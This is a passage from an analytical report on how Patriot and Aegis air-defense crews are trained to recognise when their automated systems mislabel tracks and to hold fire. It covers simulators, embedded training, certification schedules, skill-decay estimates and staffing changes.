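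Thorough feedback also makes a scenario easier to remember, which can make it less useful for repeat training. Hawley and Mares estimate that a scenario stops being useful after about three uses, but they give no data for this, and the number probably varies. Trainees may remember a jet disguised as a missile after one session, while an ordinary raid with many tracks could stay useful for longer.

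If the rule is roughly right, a battery with six override scenarios and one session a week would use them up in 18 weeks, which is shorter than many deployments. Moving the same event to a different map wouldn't help much if the crew still knew that the lone track from the north was a friendly jet. The instructor would also have to change the clues, so that the lone track was sometimes a real missile.

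A unit should also reserve a few scenarios for testing, much as Arthur and Day saved an unfamiliar mission for the end. Repeating a scenario is still a sensible way to drill console steps, which should become automatic.

### When a simulator helps

The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) judges training by how well people perform after long disuse of a skill (durability) and in conditions unlike those in training (flexibility). Air-defense crews need both. In a simulator, they can get practice that isn't available on watch and learn afterward what a doubtful track really was.

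How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on which part of the override the crew is practicing. The table below applies the research to each part.

| Part of the override | What the simulator needs | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an odd track | Long periods of ordinary traffic with correct labels | Exact copies of the controls |
| Questioning the label | Believable errors and conflicting clues | Classified details of the system |
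| Consulting others | Other people on the radio, including slow or unhelpful ones | A detailed radar picture |
| Carrying out the console steps | The real sequence of actions and a strict time limit | A complicated battle |

The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer fits the second row best. Its still pictures and menus can't build speed at the console, and a trainee working alone gets no practice at challenging an officer. It also gathers the relevant facts onto one page, which lets beginners concentrate on the decision but gives them no practice at finding the facts themselves. Some of Casner's pilots failed at that part of the skill when they didn't check their second altimeter.

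A simulator can do harm if its automation is unrealistic. Operators who train for months with a simulated computer that never makes a mistake get used to accepting its decisions, and a realistic console may strengthen the habit. If the simulated computer is wrong in every session, they may learn to distrust it and hesitate over real missiles. Hawley and Mares describe a fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust, and warn commanders not to underestimate how hard it is to train crews to avoid both.

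One safeguard is to score both missed missiles and shots at friendly aircraft. In a test with ten real missiles and ten friendly jets that the computer has labeled as missiles, a crew that always holds fire would save all ten jets, and a crew that always trusts the computer would stop all ten missiles. Either crew would look excellent if evaluators counted only one result, but a crew would have to tell the missiles from the jets to do well on both.

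### Preparing for the extreme case

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that simulators are least reliable for the extreme situations in which people most need their training. Engineers can't simulate a fault that nobody knows about, and even for a fault they can predict, they may not know how the system would behave. Hawley and Mares add that surprise scenarios can mislead trainees into thinking they have seen everything they could meet in combat.

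Casner's experiment gives this objection some support, since earlier practice with puzzling instrument readings did not measurably help the pilots with the experiment's hidden faults. But the experiment had only 16 pilots, so the comparison could have missed a benefit, and the airline training may have been brief.

Situations that are extreme for an operator are often already familiar to someone else. Before the 2003 war, the Army's own tests had shown that Patriot could mislabel tracks, so trainers could have simulated the problem years before anyone died because of it. Graves and colleagues make a similar case for their program, which uses a simulator to present problems early in a career that an operator might otherwise not meet for many years. The program aims to teach a way of reasoning that operators can apply to problems unlike those they trained on. A crew that has learned to check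 a suspicious track against other sources could do so even if the cause of the error was new.

This reply is convincing for errors that leave a clue, such as a speed or height that doesn't fit the label, but weaker when a new fault corrupts the sources the crew would check. Gettysburg's crew had trouble with both the jets' identification replies and the shared picture of the airspace on the same night. A simulator could include several failures at once, but its designers would still have to think of that combination.

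Simulators also cannot easily reproduce surprise. Soldiers who report for an override exercise know that something is about to go wrong, which makes it much easier to doubt the computer. Instructors could hide a few mislabeled tracks in long, routine sessions without warning, to test whether the crew notices a problem as well as whether it can solve one. That would take many more simulator hours per error the crew sees, so units would probably have to reserve it for occasional tests and use shorter drills for most practice.

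## Embedded training, certification and exercises in units

Few units have enough simulator time for long, routine sessions with an occasional hidden error. They can get more simulator time on equipment they already own. Patriot and Aegis both have embedded training, which is software in the operational system that shows simulated targets on the crew's consoles. Certification tests and larger exercises then check whether crews can use what they practiced. The timing of the training, tests and exercises determines how long a rarely used skill goes without practice.

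### Simulated targets on real consoles

*The Advanced Embedded Training System (AETS)* (Zachary, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, 1999) describes how embedded training worked on Aegis ships in the 1990s. The ship's computers ran a simulated mission, and the air-defense team worked through it at the workstations it used on watch. A typical simulated mission had up to 100 tracks. In an hour, most team members selected hundreds of track symbols, many of them dozens of times, and made thousands of keystrokes and dozens of spoken announcements.

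A sailor in one of these sessions might find that an unidentified track is emitting signals from a radar that guides a particular missile. Only two types of aircraft carry that missile, and one flies faster than the other, so the sailor looks up the track's speed and makes a tentative identification. The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer collects such facts on one page, but on the ship's consoles the sailor has to know where to find them and remember what a teammate said about the signals a minute earlier.

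Patriot crews can fight simulated air battles on their operational equipment. The Army also has stand-alone trainers, but Armed Forces Journal reports that they mainly supported Army schools.

Embedded training uses the real console, so crews practice with the actual displays and controls. It also saves the cost of building a copy, which Zachary and colleagues say is often among the largest costs of a training system. A ship's team can train at sea without flying targets or firing missiles.

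The main drawback of embedded training is that it ties up equipment. If a Patriot battery has one engagement control station and four crews, and each crew needs two hours of simulated battle a week, the station spends eight hours a week showing simulated targets, and another unit has to cover the airspace during those hours. That is easy to arrange at a home base. On a deployment, when crews stand watch around the clock and their skills are most at risk from disuse, a commander may not be able to spare the station at all.

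The extra hours also add wear to consoles, generators and cooling equipment, and the training software needs its own upkeep. According to MilitarySpot, Navy instructors teach ships' crews to maintain embedded training systems as well as the radar and missile launchers.

Halldale's *Modernize the System* describes the Reconfigurable Tabletop Trainer, a computer-based trainer that imitates Patriot's displays and controls on two 30-inch touch screens and can train several crews at once. The Army has sent it to some deployed units. A battery with one could train a crew while another stands watch, but the trainer needs updating whenever Patriot's software changes.

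Neither kind of equipment supplies feedback by itself. On the Aegis ships that Zachary and colleagues studied, the simulation did not help trainers follow what each sailor did, so a ship needed nearly one trainer for every trainee. The trainers were more experienced members of the same team who had no professional training as instructors and no standard curriculum. Some concentrated on which buttons to press and others on tactics or teamwork. The system gave them no recording of console actions or voice-circuit conversations, so they could not go back and check what they had missed.

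### The Navy's attempt to automate the feedback

In the late 1990s, the Navy paid for a prototype that added automated coaching to the Aegis simulation. Its developers, including Zachary and his co-authors, wanted one instructor to be able to train four people.

The program recorded what trainees typed, what they said and where they looked. At the same time, a model of each sailor's job predicted the important actions the situation called for, such as warning an approaching aircraft to change course once it came within a certain distance. The program checked whether the trainee took the predicted action within a reasonable period, then revised its estimate of what the trainee knew. It did not judge individual keystrokes, because there are many correct ways to call up the same information.

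One version made those revisions with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. As an invented example, suppose the program thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a sailor knows the warning rule. Sailors who know it give the warning 90 percent of the time, and sailors who don't give it 20 percent of the time, perhaps because a teammate prompts them. If the sailor gives no warning, the estimate becomes:

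chance that the sailor knows the rule = (0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.33

One missed warning lowers the estimate from 80 to 33 percent, which gives the instructor a specific point to raise with the sailor after the session.

Timing the feedback was harder. Hawley and Mares want trainees to retry a task immediately after a mistake, but stopping the simulation for one sailor would stop it for the whole team. The sailors were too busy to read much advice during a battle. The developers therefore limited automatic messages during the session to brief, specific points and left detailed discussion for afterward. Instructors carried handheld computers on which they received the program's assessments and recorded written and spoken notes. The developers intended the team to use this material to review its communication, information exchange, leadership and support for one another.

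In August 1998, teams worked through four scenarios on a four-console laboratory version of the system. Zachary and colleagues say the sessions demonstrated its training value and that Navy instructors and operators were enthusiastic. They call the evaluation formative, meant to improve the design, and give no scores. A photograph of the laboratory shows two instructors with four trainees, twice as many instructors as the developers were aiming for, though both may not have been needed. The trial is good evidence that the software could follow a team, but weak evidence that teams learned more from it.

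The program's standard for a correct action came from doctrine, standard procedures and other explicit sources. That works well for a warning at a set distance, but less well for overrides, when the display is wrong and the crew has to doubt information that the procedure assumes is correct. An instructor would still have to judge whether the crew had good reasons for holding fire.

Later shore trainers have adopted part of the idea. The Navy has software that lets Aegis teams replay the decisions they made during a session, according to ExecutiveGov's *CIAT Showcases NSWC Visualization Training Tech During Open Day Event*. A replay gives the instructor and the crew the same record, so they don't have to rely on memory for when someone first questioned a track.

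### Why Patriot's version fell short

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory concluded that Patriot's embedded training was not suitable for building expertise. The problem was worst in the middle of the training sequence, which was supposed to prepare crews for the wider network simulations. Staff at those simulations often found the crews unready.

Hawley's Armed Forces Journal article gives no scores and does not specify which features of the embedded training failed. He considered expert teaching the most important part of the remedy his team demonstrated with an operational unit. Hawley (2007), *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery*, is the laboratory's report on such a demonstration with a Patriot battalion. The old sessions may have failed mainly because no expert was watching. If so, the same software with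 a good instructor might have worked much better, but the team did not test that combination.

The Army now wants more embedded training across its equipment. In April 2026, Amit Kapadia, chief engineer of its synthetic environment program, said service leaders no longer want "separate boxes" for training (Magnuson, 2026, *Army Moving Toward 'Embedded Training' to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises*). By contrast, after Hawley's demonstration, Patriot units gained the option of buying separate boxes to supplement the training on their consoles. A separate box may be the only practical way to train for a battery that can't take its station off watch.

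Combining simulated and live training could still help with overrides. Instructors might give a real friendly aircraft a false missile label on the training display and see whether the crew notices that its speed and height don't match a missile's. The crew would practice on real radar data, with its clutter and gaps. Designers would have to make it impossible for a simulated label to reach a live launcher or for a crew to dismiss a real missile as part of the exercise.

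Brooks and colleagues also recommended building training into weapon systems where feasible. Their model was Future Combat Systems, an Army family of networked vehicles and sensors whose planners made training a key requirement from the start. The Pentagon canceled the program in 2009, so it shows how to plan for embedded training but not whether the training would have maintained units' skills.

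### From basic skills to Table XII

Practice on the consoles helps prepare crews for certification. The 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery, the Patriot battalion whose deadlines Hawley and his colleagues compared with Israeli training, divided its gunnery program into four blocks.

| Block | Tables | Deadline after arrival | Air battle the soldier must be able to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic skills | I–IV | 90 days | Low intensity (difficulty level 5) |
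| Intermediate skills | V–VIII | 180 days | Medium intensity (level 11) |
| Advanced skills | IX–XII | 270 days | High intensity (level 16) |
| Sustainment | After XII | Rest of the assignment | No new level |

In each of the first three blocks, soldiers also had to show that they understood air-defense tactics and pass every task for their position in the crew. The battalion tracked individuals on one form and crews on another, so a commander could see when a soldier was certified but was not yet in a certified crew.

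Some interviewees called the Table VIII test a learner's permit because of what it leaves out. Hawley and Mares describe a newly certified crew as a novice crew, tested on standard problems with "no tricks and few ambiguities". They think air defenders should have learned from the 2003 incidents that a certified crew is not necessarily qualified.

Later tables make the battle harder, but the program's descriptions grade battles by intensity, not ambiguity. A crew could complete a crowded level 16 scenario without ever having to doubt the computer if every label is correct. Whether Table XII tests a crew's ability to override the computer depends on what the battalion puts in the scenario.

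The deadlines also allow little time to become expert. If a soldier trained 40 hours a week for all 270 days, the total would be about 1,540 hours, less than a third of the 5,000 that Hawley and Mares take as the minimum for an entry-level expert. Hours at the Army school would add to that total, while guard duty, maintenance and leave would reduce it. Hawley and Mares accept that a unit may need fixed deadlines to report its readiness, but they would prefer people to move on only when they can do the work.

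A fixed certification date puts pressure on evaluators too. If a crew is still making mistakes on day 175, its leaders can report a missed deadline or decide that the mistakes weren't serious. Hawley and Mares warn against "rubber rulers" and recommend that someone oversee the instructors, the scenarios, the performance standards and the reviews after each exercise. Without such checks, crews certified on schedule may vary in skill from one battery to the next.

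The sustainment block matters most for skill decay, but it is the least specific. Soldiers read manuals, attend tactical seminars and get periodic refresher training for as long as they stay in the unit. Hawley and Mares give no interval for the refreshers. Reading and seminars help people understand the system, but Kluge and Frank's experiments suggest that they do less to preserve hands-on skill. In the first nine months, a soldier in this battalion faced a deadline every three months. After that, the amount of hands-on practice depended on the commander's other demands.

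### The Navy's route from school to strike group

Sailors first practice in simulators ashore. New operations specialists, who track radar contacts, train at Great Lakes, Illinois, in a simulated combat information center that runs realistic scenarios, according to *Ready*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Their school finished modernizing its course in 2022.

Whole teams then use larger simulators near their home ports. DVIDS describes a combined trainer for air and missile defense and anti-submarine warfare, which opened in San Diego in December 2018 and in Norfolk, Virginia, in July 2019. The Navy's Aegis training center has two smaller versions without the anti-submarine part. Lansdale (2024), in *SCSTC Delivers Aegis Training to the Waterfront*, reports that a third opened at Norfolk.

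These sites help most when a ship is in maintenance and its own consoles are switched off or dismantled. A team that trained only on its ship could lose months of practice while the ship is in a shipyard. But the sites have limited capacity. If one trainer serves 40 ships and each team needs a week, the trainer is busy for 40 weeks of the year. Teams that want to practice every six months have to find the second week somewhere else, probably on their own consoles.

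MilitarySpot describes a first phase of shipboard training that concentrates on maintenance, in which instructors teach sailors to assess, align and repair their combat systems. A crew that knows how to test its equipment is better able to tell a missing identification reply from a broken receiver. Gettysburg's watch lacked that knowledge on the night it fired on the two jets.

The Navy also links simulators so that ships, aircraft and headquarters in different places can fight the same simulated battle. In March 2006, US Navy, Air Force and Army units and their allies completed a linked exercise in 72 hours. Three years earlier, it would have taken more than two weeks. More exercises meant more work for evaluators, because most simulators couldn't assess performance automatically. The Aegis coaching project had tried to solve the same problem inside one ship.

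Ships then train together at sea before they deploy. A linked exercise can replace part of this training when fuel or ships are scarce. After the Navy cut their group sail to two days, Gettysburg and its carrier's air wing could have rehearsed the return of strike aircraft many times in simulators, but they would probably not have discovered that the cruiser's identification system was unreliable. Simulated aircraft reply correctly to identification queries unless the scenario's author programs an error, and a crew that sees perfect replies in every exercise may trust real replies too much.

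### Live firing

Firing a real missile tests whether the radar, launcher, missile and crew work together. It also lets a crew hear and feel a launch, which no console can reproduce. But live firings are rare, and some are held for purposes other than training.

Army Technology describes a Raytheon demonstration in which nine Patriot missiles engaged unmanned targets at McGregor Range, New Mexico, as part of an annual program. The countries that use Patriot contribute randomly chosen missiles, which lets engineers check whether missiles still work after years in storage. At most nine crews could have gained firing experience from the demonstration. A crew that serves together for two or three years could easily never fire a missile.

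Live firing also gives little practice in overriding the computer, because the range is clear of other traffic, the crew knows a target is coming, and the right decision is to shoot. A battery can practice holding fire without using a missile. With its launchers disabled, it can track and identify real friendly aircraft as often as pilots are willing to fly past. Ten such flights would teach a crew more about overriding the computer than one successful launch.

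### Practice every 6 months and every 12 months

Neither service publicly describes a standard interval for practicing an override, but six and twelve months are plausible gaps between major exercises. The table applies Tatel's regression line to the class of operators in the earlier example, who averaged 80 points for accuracy and 20 seconds for speed at the end of training. It assumes each exercise restores them to that level.

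| Measure | Practice every 6 months | Practice every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy just before the next exercise | 73 points (*d* = −0.72) | 68 points (*d* = −1.18) |
| Average accuracy loss between exercises | *d* = −0.48 | *d* = −0.72 |
| Time to act just before the next exercise | 22.6 seconds (*d* = −0.52) | 24.5 seconds (*d* = −0.90) |
| Average loss of speed between exercises | *d* = −0.33 | *d* = −0.52 |
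| Share of the time below 75 points | A little under half | Nearly three-quarters |

Because the line is straight, the average loss over each interval equals the loss at its midpoint. An attack can come at any time, so the average is a better guide to a crew's likely condition than its score on exercise day.

Practicing twice as often reduces the worst accuracy loss by about 40 percent and the average by a third. The reductions are less than half because the line's intercept is a fixed loss that applies however soon the next exercise comes. On real-world tasks alone, Tatel's monthly decline is slower, so six more months without practice would add about 0.3 standard deviations of loss instead of 0.46.

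Commanders should not rely too heavily on these differences, because accuracy losses vary between studies by more than the gap between the two schedules. The type of task could easily matter more than whether a unit practices once or twice a year. Tatel's estimates also apply more directly to the console steps than to judging that the computer is wrong.

The bottom row depends on the standard the unit sets. If a crew needs 75 points to stop a bad shot in time, it falls below that level a little over three months after each exercise. The battalion's deadlines for its new soldiers were three months apart, which would roughly have kept them above that level if each table tested that skill. If the crew needed only 65 points, an annual exercise would be enough.

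An exercise schedule can also make practice look more frequent than it is. Suppose a battalion holds an exercise every six months, but only one in four includes a friendly aircraft that the computer has labeled as a missile. A crew then sees the problem once every two years. If two officers take turns at the console, each handles it once every four years, although the unit's records would show both as having trained every six months. Four years is well beyond the longest gap in Tatel's regression.

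Embedded training is the most practical way to shorten the interval between practice sessions. A battery could add ten minutes of hold-fire drills to a routine session each month without outside evaluators. For the console steps, Schendel and Hagman's machine-gun experiment suggests that a longer drill every two months might work about as well. Judgment problems need more preparation, because an instructor has to write new ones and discuss the crew's reasoning afterward.

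### Whether units do the training

A training schedule helps only if crews complete it and its content matches the job. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, has criticized the content, writing in its fiscal year 2014 report that Patriot training "remains inadequate" to prepare operators for complex engagements. The office's director had said much the same after a test several years earlier, so a decade of criticism since the 2003 incidents had not solved the problem.

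Brooks and colleagues found in 2012 that the Army had upgraded Patriot for more than 20 years without improving the training tools and lessons to match. This creates a problem that resembles skill decay, because an operator who remembers everything from the original course may still do worse each year as the system's behavior changes. Refresher training on the old lessons would preserve outdated knowledge, and the operator would still get full marks on a retention test based on those lessons.

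These findings are more than a decade old and concern the quality of training more than how many crews complete it. Recent accounts from units show that exercises take place. *1-7 ADA MRE* (Rosales, 2026) describes a rehearsal that a Patriot battalion held at Fort Bragg from 8 to 13 January 2026. Soldiers operated and maintained their equipment and responded to simulated air threats. The exercise also tested the link between the crews and the battalion's staff. When brigade staff and outside observers found a weakness, they had soldiers rethink their tactics.

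Hawley's team found this kind of feedback lacking in 2005 and 2006. The battalion also encouraged soldiers to report problems, which could make it easier for a junior operator to speak up about a strange track. However, the account is an Army news story that doesn't include scores, whether any of the simulated threats was a mislabeled friendly aircraft, or how many overrides crews practiced, if any, during the six days of rehearsal.

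### Deployments, missile stocks and a new specialty

Demand for air defense makes regular training harder. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Military Times, batteries of THAAD, a longer-range Army missile-defense system, are stationed in Guam and South Korea and have deployed regularly to the Middle East to defend Israel and support US operations in Iran. Patriot units are also in demand, as the defense of Al Udeid showed. A deployed battery may have no other battery nearby to cover for it while it trains, and one that has just come home has equipment to repair and new soldiers to certify.

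Combat replaces only part of the lost training. Crews that fight off missile raids may go a whole deployment without once holding fire on a track that the computer has labeled a threat, so a commander who counts the deployment as a year of training would overestimate how much they have practiced that skill.

Heavy use of interceptors affects training less than it might seem, because crews can fight simulated battles and practice holding fire without using missiles. If stocks run low, live firing is an obvious thing to cut, since each missile fired in practice is one fewer for a real attack. Scarcity could also lead units to drill firing fewer missiles at each target and choosing which threats to leave alone. These are difficult judgments, and practicing them would compete with practicing overrides for the same simulator hours.

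The Army is changing its air-defense jobs at the same time. Military Times reported in 2026 that a new specialty, 14W, would combine the two existing Patriot specialties, 14T and 14E, whose soldiers operate the fire-control equipment. Soldiers in 14W would work on both Patriot and THAAD. The Army planned to launch the specialty on 1 October 2026 and was looking for about 300 volunteers, from private first class to sergeant first class.

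The report is somewhat unclear about the job. It describes soldiers who will operate and maintain the two systems, but the job title is Air and Missile Defense Systems Repairer. The request for 300 volunteers also seems to point more to a smaller group of specialists than to the immediate transfer of every Patriot soldier.

Upkeep fills much of an ordinary Patriot shift. If 14W soldiers mainly do repairs, they could take over some of this work, and operators might gain time for simulated battles that would help them keep their skills. Commanders would have to protect that time from other duties.

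If the same soldiers have to operate both Patriot and THAAD, they will probably practice each skill less. THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles at greater heights than Patriot, far above normal air traffic, so time on a THAAD console gives little experience with friendly aircraft. Habits from one system could interfere with the other, especially where similar controls do different things. A soldier returning to Patriot after two years on THAAD would have a record of recent missile-defense experience but would have had little practice in those two years at identifying friendly aircraft, the skill Patriot crews needed in 2003.

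The move will also take experienced people away from existing crews, at least at first. A sergeant first class who volunteers may be the person who runs the battery's informal drills and notices when a new operator accepts labels too readily. The battery can fill the sergeant's position quickly, but the replacement's crew will have to rebuild its habits of checking one another.
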